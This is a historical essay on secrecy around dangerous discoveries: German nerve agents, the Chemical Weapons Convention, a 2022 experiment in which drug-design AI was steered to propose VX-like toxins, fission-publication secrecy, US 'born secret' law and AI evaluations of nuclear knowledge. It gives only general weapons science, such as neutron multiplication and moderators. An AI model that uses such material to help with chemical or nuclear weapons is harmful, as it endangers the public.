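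Schrader and his employer were therefore legally required to tell the army. The ordinance kept the discovery from other countries and the public by handing it to the Nazi government, which had the wish and the means to make a weapon of it. I.G. Farben's research had also given that government a compound it could not have found listed as a weapon in Beilstein, the handbook of organic chemistry. German factories had made at least 12,000 tons of tabun by the end of the war, according to *Simple Chemical and Cholinesterase Methods for the Detection of Nerve Agents*.

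Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017) reports that the Allies knew nothing of these weapons, and cites a US Army textbook for the claim that attacks with them might have changed the outcome of the war. Germany alone had the weapons for about eight years, longer than BASF's lead in ammonia, but never used them.

One explanation is that German leaders did not know how well they had kept the secret. At his Nuremberg trial, Otto Ambros, I.G. Farben's expert on chemical weapons, described a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943. In his testimony, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, Hitler said that Germany had a monopoly in tabun. Ambros replied that tabun was probably known abroad, since a publication had described it in 1902 and sarin had appeared in patents. In the continuation of the testimony on the history site PHDN,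 Ambros said he had also warned Hitler that other countries could soon copy the German agents and make far more of them.

As a defendant, Ambros had good reason to present himself as the man who talked Hitler out of using gas. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told a similar story in his memoirs, but he also had a reputation to repair, and HistoryNet argues that historians have misjudged the meeting's effect. Ambros testified that Hitler did not want to use gas, although people around him did. Fear of retaliation, perhaps with other weapons, is another possible reason Germany held back, and the question remains open. If Ambros's account is right, though, secrecy worked against the Germans, because a surprise weapon is most useful to a government that knows its enemy lacks it, and they could not tell whether Allied silence meant ignorance or a secret programme.

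The secrecy around tabun helped the Allies only by luck. Their soldiers and doctors could not prepare for it, and their safety depended on Hitler's decision not to use it. Openness would also have been dangerous, because other governments wanted nerve agents once they knew of them. The United States made more than 16,000 tons of sarin in the 1950s, the Soviet Union made thousands of tons in the 1960s, and Iraq produced both tabun and sarin in the 1980s. Secrecy therefore probably kept tabun out of other arsenals until 1945, but it would not have done so indefinitely. The British chemist Bernard Saunders had made a related poison by 1941, and in 1952 another chemist in Britain, Ranajit Ghosh, prepared an insecticide, amiton, that became the prototype for a new family of nerve agents.

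Secrecy also protected people who had committed crimes. *Chemical Weapons Research on Soldiers and Concentration Camp Inmates in Nazi Germany* (Schmaltz, 2017) describes how camp prisoners had to work in the tabun plant at Dyhernfurth with inadequate protection, which severely damaged their health. Accidents there killed even some of the German workers. From the autumn of 1944 the army and the companies systematically destroyed their records, and officials gave the orders only by word of mouth, so historians still cannot establish everything that happened.

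### A ban on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been the main international control on chemical weapons since 1997, and it leaves most chemistry public. Its central rule avoids a weakness that Haber had exploited in the Hague agreements, which prohibited shells filled only with poison. Testifying to a committee of the German parliament in the early 1920s, Haber argued that Germany had complied with them because the chlorine clouds involved no shells and the later gas shells also contained explosive.

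The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so it covers even poisons that nobody has invented yet. Under its general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical, or ingredient for making one, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks can therefore keep tons of chlorine, but an army that puts the same chlorine in a bomb breaks the treaty.

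Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the convention adds a system for watching particular substances. It sorts them into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their ordinary uses:

| List | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents and close relatives with few or no peaceful uses | Tabun, sarin, mustard gas |
| Schedule 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry does not make in large quantities | Amiton |
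| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that have served as weapons, or can help make them, and that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, a war gas now used to make plastics |

A member country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Governments declare their plants and their production above set amounts to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors to check the declarations. They must also declare many factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, because such a plant might switch to making more dangerous ones.

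Chlorine is on none of the three lists. It is too widely used to monitor routinely, so only the general purpose criterion applies to it. The OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, more than four years after Syria had joined the convention. That criterion made the attack plainly illegal and gave the investigators a basis for naming those responsible, but it did not prevent the attack. Controls on nerve agents are stronger because they can cover the ingredients and the factories, which are harder for a government to hide than a few cylinders of chlorine.

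### The drug-discovery experiment of 2022

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published an experiment in which drug-design software proposed poisons. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited the company to tell a conference how AI for drug discovery might be misused. The authors admitted that they had never thought about this before.

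The company's program normally searched for molecules that would treat a disease without poisoning the patient. For the experiment, the team set it to favour toxicity and steered it towards compounds like VX, one of the most toxic nerve agents. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included VX itself, other known agents, and new molecules that the program predicted to be more toxic than any publicly known agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program could run on a 2015 Mac.

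The authors published the result but left out details of the method, which they showed only to the reviewers. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recalls that Spiez approved the text before submission and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. Publication took five months, and the journal released the article before telling the authors.

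These cuts may have done little to protect anyone. The company's program resembled open-source software, its training data came from a public database, and the article still announced that the approach worked, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. But the White House, the FBI and organisers of an OPCW workshop all contacted the researchers after the article appeared, and the researchers could hardly have warned them without saying what the software had done. Ekins still asks whether they should have published. He has since recommended that developers offer such tools through an interface where they can control access.

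The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) overstates what the program produced by calling the 40,000 molecules "blueprints". The program generated structures with predicted toxicities but no instructions for making them, and the team made none of them. It also generated VX and other known agents, which is fair evidence that its predictions had some validity, but this does not establish that any particular new molecule is as poisonous as predicted or would survive storage.

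Anyone who wanted a weapon would still have to work out how to make the molecule, obtain ingredients that the convention may restrict, produce it without dying, and find a way to deliver it. I.G. Farben, one of the world's largest chemical companies, took until 1942 to get from Schrader's spilled drop to production at Dyhernfurth. The 2022 experiment tested none of those later steps, so it doesn't show how much time AI might save on them.

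## The attempt to keep fission research secret

Companies and armies made most of the decisions about secrecy for ammonia and poison gas. In 1939, before any government had taken much interest in their work, a few nuclear physicists tried to keep German scientists from learning whether uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Their plan failed within weeks, but American physicists adopted a similar one in 1940.

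### Why the number of neutrons mattered

A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei, can split into two smaller nuclei, a process called fission. The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered this in December 1938 and published it almost at once. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (Frisch, 1939) compared fission to a droplet dividing in two and put the energy released at about 200 million electronvolts, tens of millions of times what a carbon atom releases when it burns. Physicists also expected fission to release neutrons. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) explained that the two fragments have a large excess of neutrons and might emit some immediately.

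Those neutrons can split more nuclei. If each fission causes k further fissions on average, the nth generation contains kⁿ fissions. With k = 2, the eightieth generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. Some neutrons escape and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, so k is always smaller than the number of neutrons released per fission. That number averages about 2.5, but at the start of 1939 nobody knew it. One neutron per fission would have ruled out a chain reaction, two would have made it barely possible, and three would have made it look likely.

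### Szilard's appeal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, began thinking about chain reactions in 1933. He patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes the patent as an attempt to control how others used the work. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian says he thinks Szilard mainly wanted the British authorities to fund research. They did not fund it, and the patent contained little worth hiding, because Szilard had not found a nucleus that would react as he described.

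In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted the patents to make money.

The discovery of fission gave Szilard the reaction he had lacked. In New York, he appealed to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University and also a recent refugee from Fascist Italy. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, meaning about 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard later said that both he and Fermi had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took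 this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought they should take precautions as if the reaction would work.

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was the most likely to look for the neutrons. He warned of bombs, suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing, and said he would cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy. The French could fairly conclude that Szilard spoke only for himself and that Fermi was a competitor. Weeks passed without a cable. In the middle of March, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in the journal *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

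### The plan of March 1939

The Columbia physicists had just found the neutrons too, and estimated about two per fission. On 15 March, as they finished writing up their results, German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

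When news of the French article arrived, Fermi thought there was nothing left to keep secret. Szilard pointed out that the number of neutrons was still unpublished. He also thought that Joliot-Curie would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans kept withholding their results, since they could read his but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, who headed the physics department.

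While Pegram considered it, Szilard's friends tried to recruit everyone else. On 31 March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled his close friend Halban a detailed proposal. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two leading British physicists promised support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that a bomb was possible or that anyone could keep such a secret from military experts.

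The French refused. Weart, who worked from the participants' letters and later interviews, found several reasons. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep to such an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, it came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. If rivals published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries could be kept from the Germans and the Soviets.

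A misunderstanding about American research made matters worse. In February, an American news agency had announced that the Carnegie group had detected neutrons from uranium, and in March it described the French result as confirming that work. But the Carnegie neutrons came from the radioactive fragments some seconds after fission, and there were too few to sustain a chain reaction. It seemed to the French that the Americans were already publishing the important facts. Szilard explained the difference between the two results by cable, and Joliot-Curie replied that he favored publishing immediately.

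The French judgement about bombs was reasonable at the time, because physicists imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium, which cannot explode. Only the rare form uranium-235, about 0.7 per cent of the natural metal, splits easily enough, and nobody had yet seriously considered separating it in quantity.

Pegram decided to release the Columbia papers as well, partly because Rabi argued, mistakenly, that the results had leaked. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew them, but Szilard had told Goldhaber himself, under a promise of secrecy.

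### What the April article set off

On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris team's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high and made a chain reaction look more certain than the evidence warranted. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the war office. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April and says a secret project at the war office followed immediately. The French work may also have encouraged Soviet physicists to approach their own authorities.

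Weart writes that Szilard's effort came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously. This probably overstates what success would have achieved. Ord notes that once Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer knew about fission, they all thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of one another. German physicists also knew about fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves. The experiment took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, so silence might have gained some months. Those months could have mattered, because war broke out in September and British and French scientists then stopped publishing on fission anyway.

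But a delay would also have held back the British, who started their research because of the same article. Wellerstein told Grace that the American effort became serious because of a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. A later start in Britain might therefore have delayed the American bomb.

MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had Katja Grace study Szilard's campaign to learn whether he had really foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced its risk. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project, but this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind the Americans for unrelated reasons.

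### Breit's committee

American physicists went on publishing after the war began in Europe. President Roosevelt had set up a small uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards, after Szilard and Albert Einstein alerted him to the subject. Szilard asked Briggs for help with secrecy and suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names and would lose the most. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

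Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked it not to print them yet. He also used the paper to pressure the government. Einstein wrote a letter warning that the paper would be published unless somebody acted to stop it.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, finally organised a system for controlling publication. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and proposed that a committee there do this work. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account released in August 1945, dates his proposal to April 1940, whereas Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. The council set up a committee for all research of military interest, and Breit led a subcommittee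 on uranium.

Breit wrote to the editors of scientific journals. When an editor was unsure about a paper on fission, he sent it to Breit, who circulated it among the subcommittee's members and told the editor their decision. They approved harmless papers for publication and restricted sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. No law required anyone to take part, but within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission.

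The government gradually took over this voluntary system. From June 1940 a new National Defense Research Committee supervised the uranium work. The committee required oaths of allegiance and told people only what they needed to know for their jobs, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets (Quist 2002, *Security Classification of Information*). The army took charge in 1942. Wellerstein told Grace that the scientists who started the system expected it to be temporary, though Congress wrote much of it into law after the war.

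### The graphite measurement

Historians have argued more about a result concerning graphite than about any other that American physicists withheld. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium-235 more readily. The moderator must absorb very few neutrons. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce.

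In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson used about four tons of graphite to measure how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. They got a very low value, which meant a graphite reactor might work. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the number secret, and Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after Pegram made the same request.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a high value for neutron absorption in graphite, and the German project turned to heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist thinks it might have redirected the German programme.

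Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the idea that a mere error put the Germans off graphite. They went back to the wartime reports and recalculated the measurements. Both sides placed a neutron source in graphite and measured L, the typical distance that neutrons diffused before something absorbed them. They then calculated absorption from

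σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

Here N is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σₐ and σₛ are cross sections, a nucleus's effective target areas for absorbing and scattering a neutron. Physicists on both sides used a value for σₛ that was about a fifth too low, so their absorption figures were too high. The corrected values still differ because the German graphite contained more boron. A boron nucleus absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as a carbon nucleus, so a few parts per million are enough to spoil a moderator.

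| Material | Absorption as measured in wartime (millibarns) | Corrected by Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, used by Bothe | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| American AGX graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American Speer graphite, 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| American AGOT graphite, used in the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 3.0 (Fermi, 1940), 7.5 (Bothe, 1941), 4.9 (Chicago, 1942) | 3.2 |

Bothe's graphite was poor. After the war Werner Heisenberg, a leading member of the German project, blamed air gaps between Bothe's blocks, but Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 per cent of air would have more than doubled the absorption, which Bothe's result rules out. Fermi's encouraging figure of 3.0 was almost certainly the product of an experimental error that happened to bring it close to the true value.

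The Americans succeeded because they found better raw material. Graphite makers start from coke, and the Speer company had discovered an unusually pure petroleum coke at a refinery in Pennsylvania. With top wartime priority, the much larger National Carbon company then produced graphite for the first reactor, which ran on 2 December 1942. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and was short of every other kind.

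The German physicists also learned about the boron without American help, when Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found it in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. When the army reviewed the project in February 1942, it acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

This evidence makes Weart's version hard to defend. If the Germans had known Fermi's number, they would have realized that their samples were at fault, and in 1940, when they still expected a short war, they might have looked for better graphite. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite at the time. But the Americans set out to obtain 250 tons, and Germany would still have lacked the coke to make that much. Secrecy over graphite probably kept a useful clue from the Germans, but it is unlikely to have changed the outcome.

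Secrecy also kept information from allies. Ord reports that British physicists misjudged graphite as a moderator too, until the Americans corrected them. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the people who needed it apparently missed it.

### Element 93

Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, withheld a paper on the path to plutonium, although a closely related paper was published. In May 1940 he sent Szilard the manuscript, which argued that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn, in steps, into a new element that should split as uranium-235 does. This element was plutonium. A bomb-maker can separate it from uranium by chemistry, whereas separating uranium-235 from uranium-238 needs enormous plants. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication.

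On 15 June, the *Physical Review* nevertheless published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had made element 93, now called neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Neptunium decays into plutonium, so they had carried out the first step of Turner's process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Breit win support for his review.

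The letter seems to have done little damage. Ord finds that governments that could have used it overlooked it at the time. Soviet scientists learned of plutonium from spies in 1943 and only then went back to the letter for details. German physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, only weeks after the letter appeared, so it could have helped them.

Withholding Turner's paper did not keep the idea from the Germans for long either, since they reached it within about two months. They then looked for plutonium itself but could not find any, because they lacked a strong enough neutron source. A reactor would have supplied enough neutrons, but they never got one to work.

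Physicists at Berkeley were more careful the next time. According to a review in *Inference* of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the team that discovered plutonium reported it in two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear in print until after the war.

### The missing names

Ord writes that in 1940 the Soviets noticed that the names of prominent physicists and chemists had begun to disappear from the journals, and concluded that the United States must be working on a bomb. The secrecy had drawn attention to the research, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

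The Soviets had inferred more than was true. Wellerstein told Grace that the American committee was then only funding experiments to find out whether a reactor or a bomb was feasible, and that a programme to produce bombs began in late 1942. The Soviets could tell from the missing papers that the Americans took fission seriously, but not how far they had got. The inference also had little immediate effect. The Soviet Union gave its nuclear research a much lower priority after Germany invaded in 1941, and the programme still had only about 20 scientists in 1943.

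Breit's committee could hardly have avoided giving this signal. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* notes that war work soon occupied most American physicists and reduced the number of papers sent for review almost to zero, so the journals would have published fewer papers even without censorship. The review was also public knowledge. Time reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

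### Why physicists agreed in 1940 and not in 1939

Only the Columbia and Paris groups were measuring the neutrons released by fission in early 1939, so the number of laboratories cannot by itself explain why Szilard's plan failed and Breit's succeeded. Szilard needed the consent of physicists in four countries, and one refusal was enough to defeat his plan. By June 1940 Britain, France and Germany had imposed their own secrecy, and German troops were overrunning France. Breit therefore had to deal only with Americans, nearly all of whom published their important work in the *Physical Review*.

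Rivalry over credit had strongly influenced the French. In 1939 Weisskopf offered them a recorded date and publication when it was safe, much the same protection that Breit later offered American authors. The offer was less valuable to the French because they did not trust the other laboratories to stay silent and needed published discoveries to raise money. American physicists in 1940 could see that their competitors were bound by the same rule.

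The war changed minds about secrecy. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed any secrecy procedure six months earlier but now felt that the country was "essentially on a war basis". But war in Europe alone did not stop publication. American journals kept printing fission research for nine months after it began, and McMillan and Abelson published their letter because nobody had checked whether it was relevant to a bomb.

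Breit's committee supplied that check. Breit could write to editors on behalf of the National Research Council, and his colleagues knew enough physics to recognise a dangerous paper. Szilard had no such standing in 1939. Weart thinks the French might have found the plan more plausible if it had come from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American scientist. However, no institution then had authority over laboratories in all four countries.

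## Bomb-design secrecy after 1945

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US War Department published a history of the Manhattan Project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it from the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. By then the silence that physicists had organised among themselves in 1940 had grown into military secrecy over laboratories and factories in a dozen states. Now that everyone knew the bomb worked, the government had to decide what was still worth keeping secret.

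### The Smyth Report

Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, shows that Smyth and Groves had nearly opposite reasons for publishing the report. Smyth thought citizens could decide on policy wisely only if they were informed, and that scientists and engineers could explain the bomb to everyone else. Groves wanted to protect what remained secret. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an official history, project officials expected that releasing some information would make the rest easier to guard. Thousands of people were about to return to ordinary jobs, and the report gave them a clear limit on what they could say. Groves warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed or sought additional information without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

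According to Smyth's letters to Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, Groves let the basic nuclear physics stay in the report but wanted the work on the weapon itself removed, along with the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. Groves argued that an average scientist could hardly do such metallurgy or chemistry without materials that were unavailable outside the project. Smyth was not entirely sure how to apply this rule, but it resembles a test of marginal risk. Foreign physicists could work out the physics for themselves, but results that had required scarce plutonium would have saved them a great deal of trouble. Groves also asked for more names in the text, because he feared that people who felt cheated of credit would claim it later and give away secrets.

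The censors' cuts left a distorted picture of the project. The plutonium works at Hanford had consumed a fifth of its resources but got only two paragraphs in Smyth's book. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls the book "brilliantly misleading", because the physics was relatively simple and the engineering and chemistry were the real challenge. Chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters for years. But his drafts had covered much of the missing work before the censors removed it, so he probably didn't mean to mislead anyone.

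In November 1945 Groves asked his adviser Richard Tolman to propose rules for releasing more information. Tolman's committee, which included Oppenheimer, doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security for long. Even so, reviewers had released only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, out of hundreds of thousands.

### Secret from conception

The first draft of the atomic energy bill, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, was more open than the law Congress passed. According to a 1980 report by the House Government Operations Committee, it would have let basic scientific results circulate freely and allowed restrictions only on the techniques for achieving them. After news of Soviet spying on the American and Canadian projects broke early in 1946, McMahon's committee dropped the distinction between results and techniques.

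The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except for data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. This reversed the usual procedure, in which information is open until an official classifies it. Lawyers came to call such information "born classified" or "born secret", though neither phrase is in the act. According to a history of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the 1946 act and its 1954 successor are the only US statutes ever to classify information directly.

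In their report on the bill, U.S. senators predicted that other nations would discover the secrets and that the protection of secrecy would weaken day by day. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* therefore controlled materials as well. It gave the Commission ownership of all fissionable material and barred anyone from producing it without the Commission's authority.

The secrecy held back civilian work. Even after the Commission relaxed its rules in 1948, researchers outside the programme could do almost nothing with uranium, plutonium or reactors. The 1954 act let companies see Restricted Data on reactors if they accepted the Commission's security rules, but it barely changed the definition of Restricted Data. In 1957 V. Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering, complained to Congress that only a favoured few knew the current problems of reactor design, so only they could be expected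 to have new ideas about them.

It has been unclear since 1947 whether the law applies to people who have never worked for the government. That year the Attorney General told the Commission that Congress had probably meant to include private research, but he suggested an amendment to remove the doubt. Congress never passed one. The question became urgent in the 1960s, when American companies began working on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The Commission spent five years drafting a rule for private Restricted Data. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, doubted that Congress would have taken the drastic step of covering private research without saying so, and the New York City Bar Association called the rule's legal basis "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional. The Commission gave up on the rule in 1969 and went back to negotiating contracts with each company.

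The Energy Department still claims this power, but the federal rules in the eCFR require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to decide personally, in writing, whether private information is Restricted Data. The department must then publish a notice, which need not give any details, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. In principle, a private citizen's idea can be secret from the moment of conception, but in practice a senior official must first learn of it.

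### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how effective this secrecy was. The US, the Soviet Union, Britain and France already had the bomb, and officials wondered how hard it would be for an unspecified "Nth country" to design one. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records.

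Livermore gave the job of designing a bomb to two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them was a weapons designer. They could use open literature, the laboratory's computers and other unclassified technical help, but had to avoid any contact with classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give them a clue. They still needed security clearances, because the law would make whatever they designed secret as soon as they thought of it.

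The laboratory had planned for one year, but Dobson and Selden took three. They finished their draft report in December 1966 and submitted the design to a hypothetical test in April 1967. They concluded that they had a credible fission weapon that did not need a test explosion. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

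Outsiders cannot fully check this verdict because the Energy Department has withheld the technical conclusions and even the list of open sources. Frank himself warned against reading too much into it. He suggested that not just any three physicists could have done the same, because Livermore selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. But they chose the harder of two known types of bomb, partly because the problem was more interesting, so a government in a hurry might have had a design sooner.

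Dobson and his colleagues recognised how much they owed to work that was already public. The scientists at Los Alamos had not known whether a bomb was possible. Even without leaked blueprints, Dobson's group knew that it was and had twenty years of published physics and engineering to draw on.

But the experimenters produced only a paper design and never had to train machinists or handle plutonium. Frank doubted that stolen blueprints would carry much of the understanding that a weapons programme needs. According to the report's appendix on costs, the main expense would be producing the fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion. The estimate was about $60 million for the plants and about $10 million a year in running costs, with a staff of several hundred.

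### *United States v. The Progressive*

Twelve years later the government tried to enforce the law against a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no access to classified documents, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the editors sent it to the Energy Department to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government went to court.

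The judge, Robert Warren, banned publication of the disputed parts on 26 March. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) is still the fullest judicial defence of design secrecy. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He also accepted that some of its contents were already public. But he found that Morland had brought together concepts that no public source described correctly, and that these might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and get the bomb sooner. Warren thought that preventing this speed-up could be reason enough for secrecy. He reasoned that a later court could lift a wrongful ban on the magazine, whereas a nuclear war would be irreversible.

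The editors replied that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and that the public needed the facts to debate nuclear policy. Warren saw no reason why that debate required technical details. His objection was sound, though Morland could fairly answer that his article was itself the evidence that the secrecy did not work.

The ban lasted less than six months. In August Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer, sent members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing much the same information as the article. The government obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter, but Wisconsin's *Madison Press Connection* published it the next day. On 17 September the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc.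 (W.D. Wis.)*, and the government did not prosecute anyone.

No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning. The Energy Department nevertheless told Congress in 1980 that it had persuaded the courts to enforce the act. This was true, but each order applied only to the publication it named, and suing made it public that an outsider had found something worth suppressing.

### What design secrecy achieved

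People usually conclude from this history that design secrets leaked and that fissile material was the real barrier. Diplomats seem to have thought so as early as 1968, when they completed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The House committee observed that the treaty in effect conceded that the know-how was public and tried to control materials instead.

Warren replied that secrecy still delays imitators. The Nth Country Experiment gives a rough estimate of that delay for a basic fission weapon. Two or three able physicists without access to secrets took about three years to design one, so a government that received a complete design could have saved at most about three years of design work. It might not have got a bomb any sooner, because a government can work on a design while it builds its reactors or enrichment plants, and the plants may take longer.

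The delay matters more to anyone who steals or buys the material, because the design may then be what holds them up. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Selden said that a technically skilled terrorist group with plenty of resources could develop a nuclear weapon. For this reason the National Security Archive, which normally campaigns for disclosure, finds it hard to fault protecting design information, even though it regards access to fissile material as the greater barrier.

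Secrecy may have delayed France's hydrogen bomb by some years, but by 1979 it had kept few countries from building one. Secrecy should matter more for hydrogen bombs than for fission bombs, since Dobson and Selden saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions. Warren pointed out that only five countries had one, 26 years after the first American test. But a country needs a fission bomb first, and India was the only other country known to have tested a fission device by 1979. The gap between a country's first fission test and its first hydrogen bomb had also tended to shrink, although France took longer than the others.

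### Testing a model without the answers

The same law makes it hard for AI developers to test whether their models can help someone build a nuclear weapon. A company can hire experts to judge whether its model's answers about cyberattacks are correct, but many of the correct answers about nuclear weapons are Restricted Data, which the government shares only with people it has cleared. Without cleared experts, a developer cannot tell whether a model's description of a weapon is accurate, and if it is, the test may itself have produced Restricted Data.

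Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”* that the Atomic Energy Act may apply directly to models. They think a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb could be illegally communicating Restricted Data even if it worked everything out from public sources, as Morland did. A company hosting a model could filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter the answers of an open-weights model, and its weights might count as Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there.

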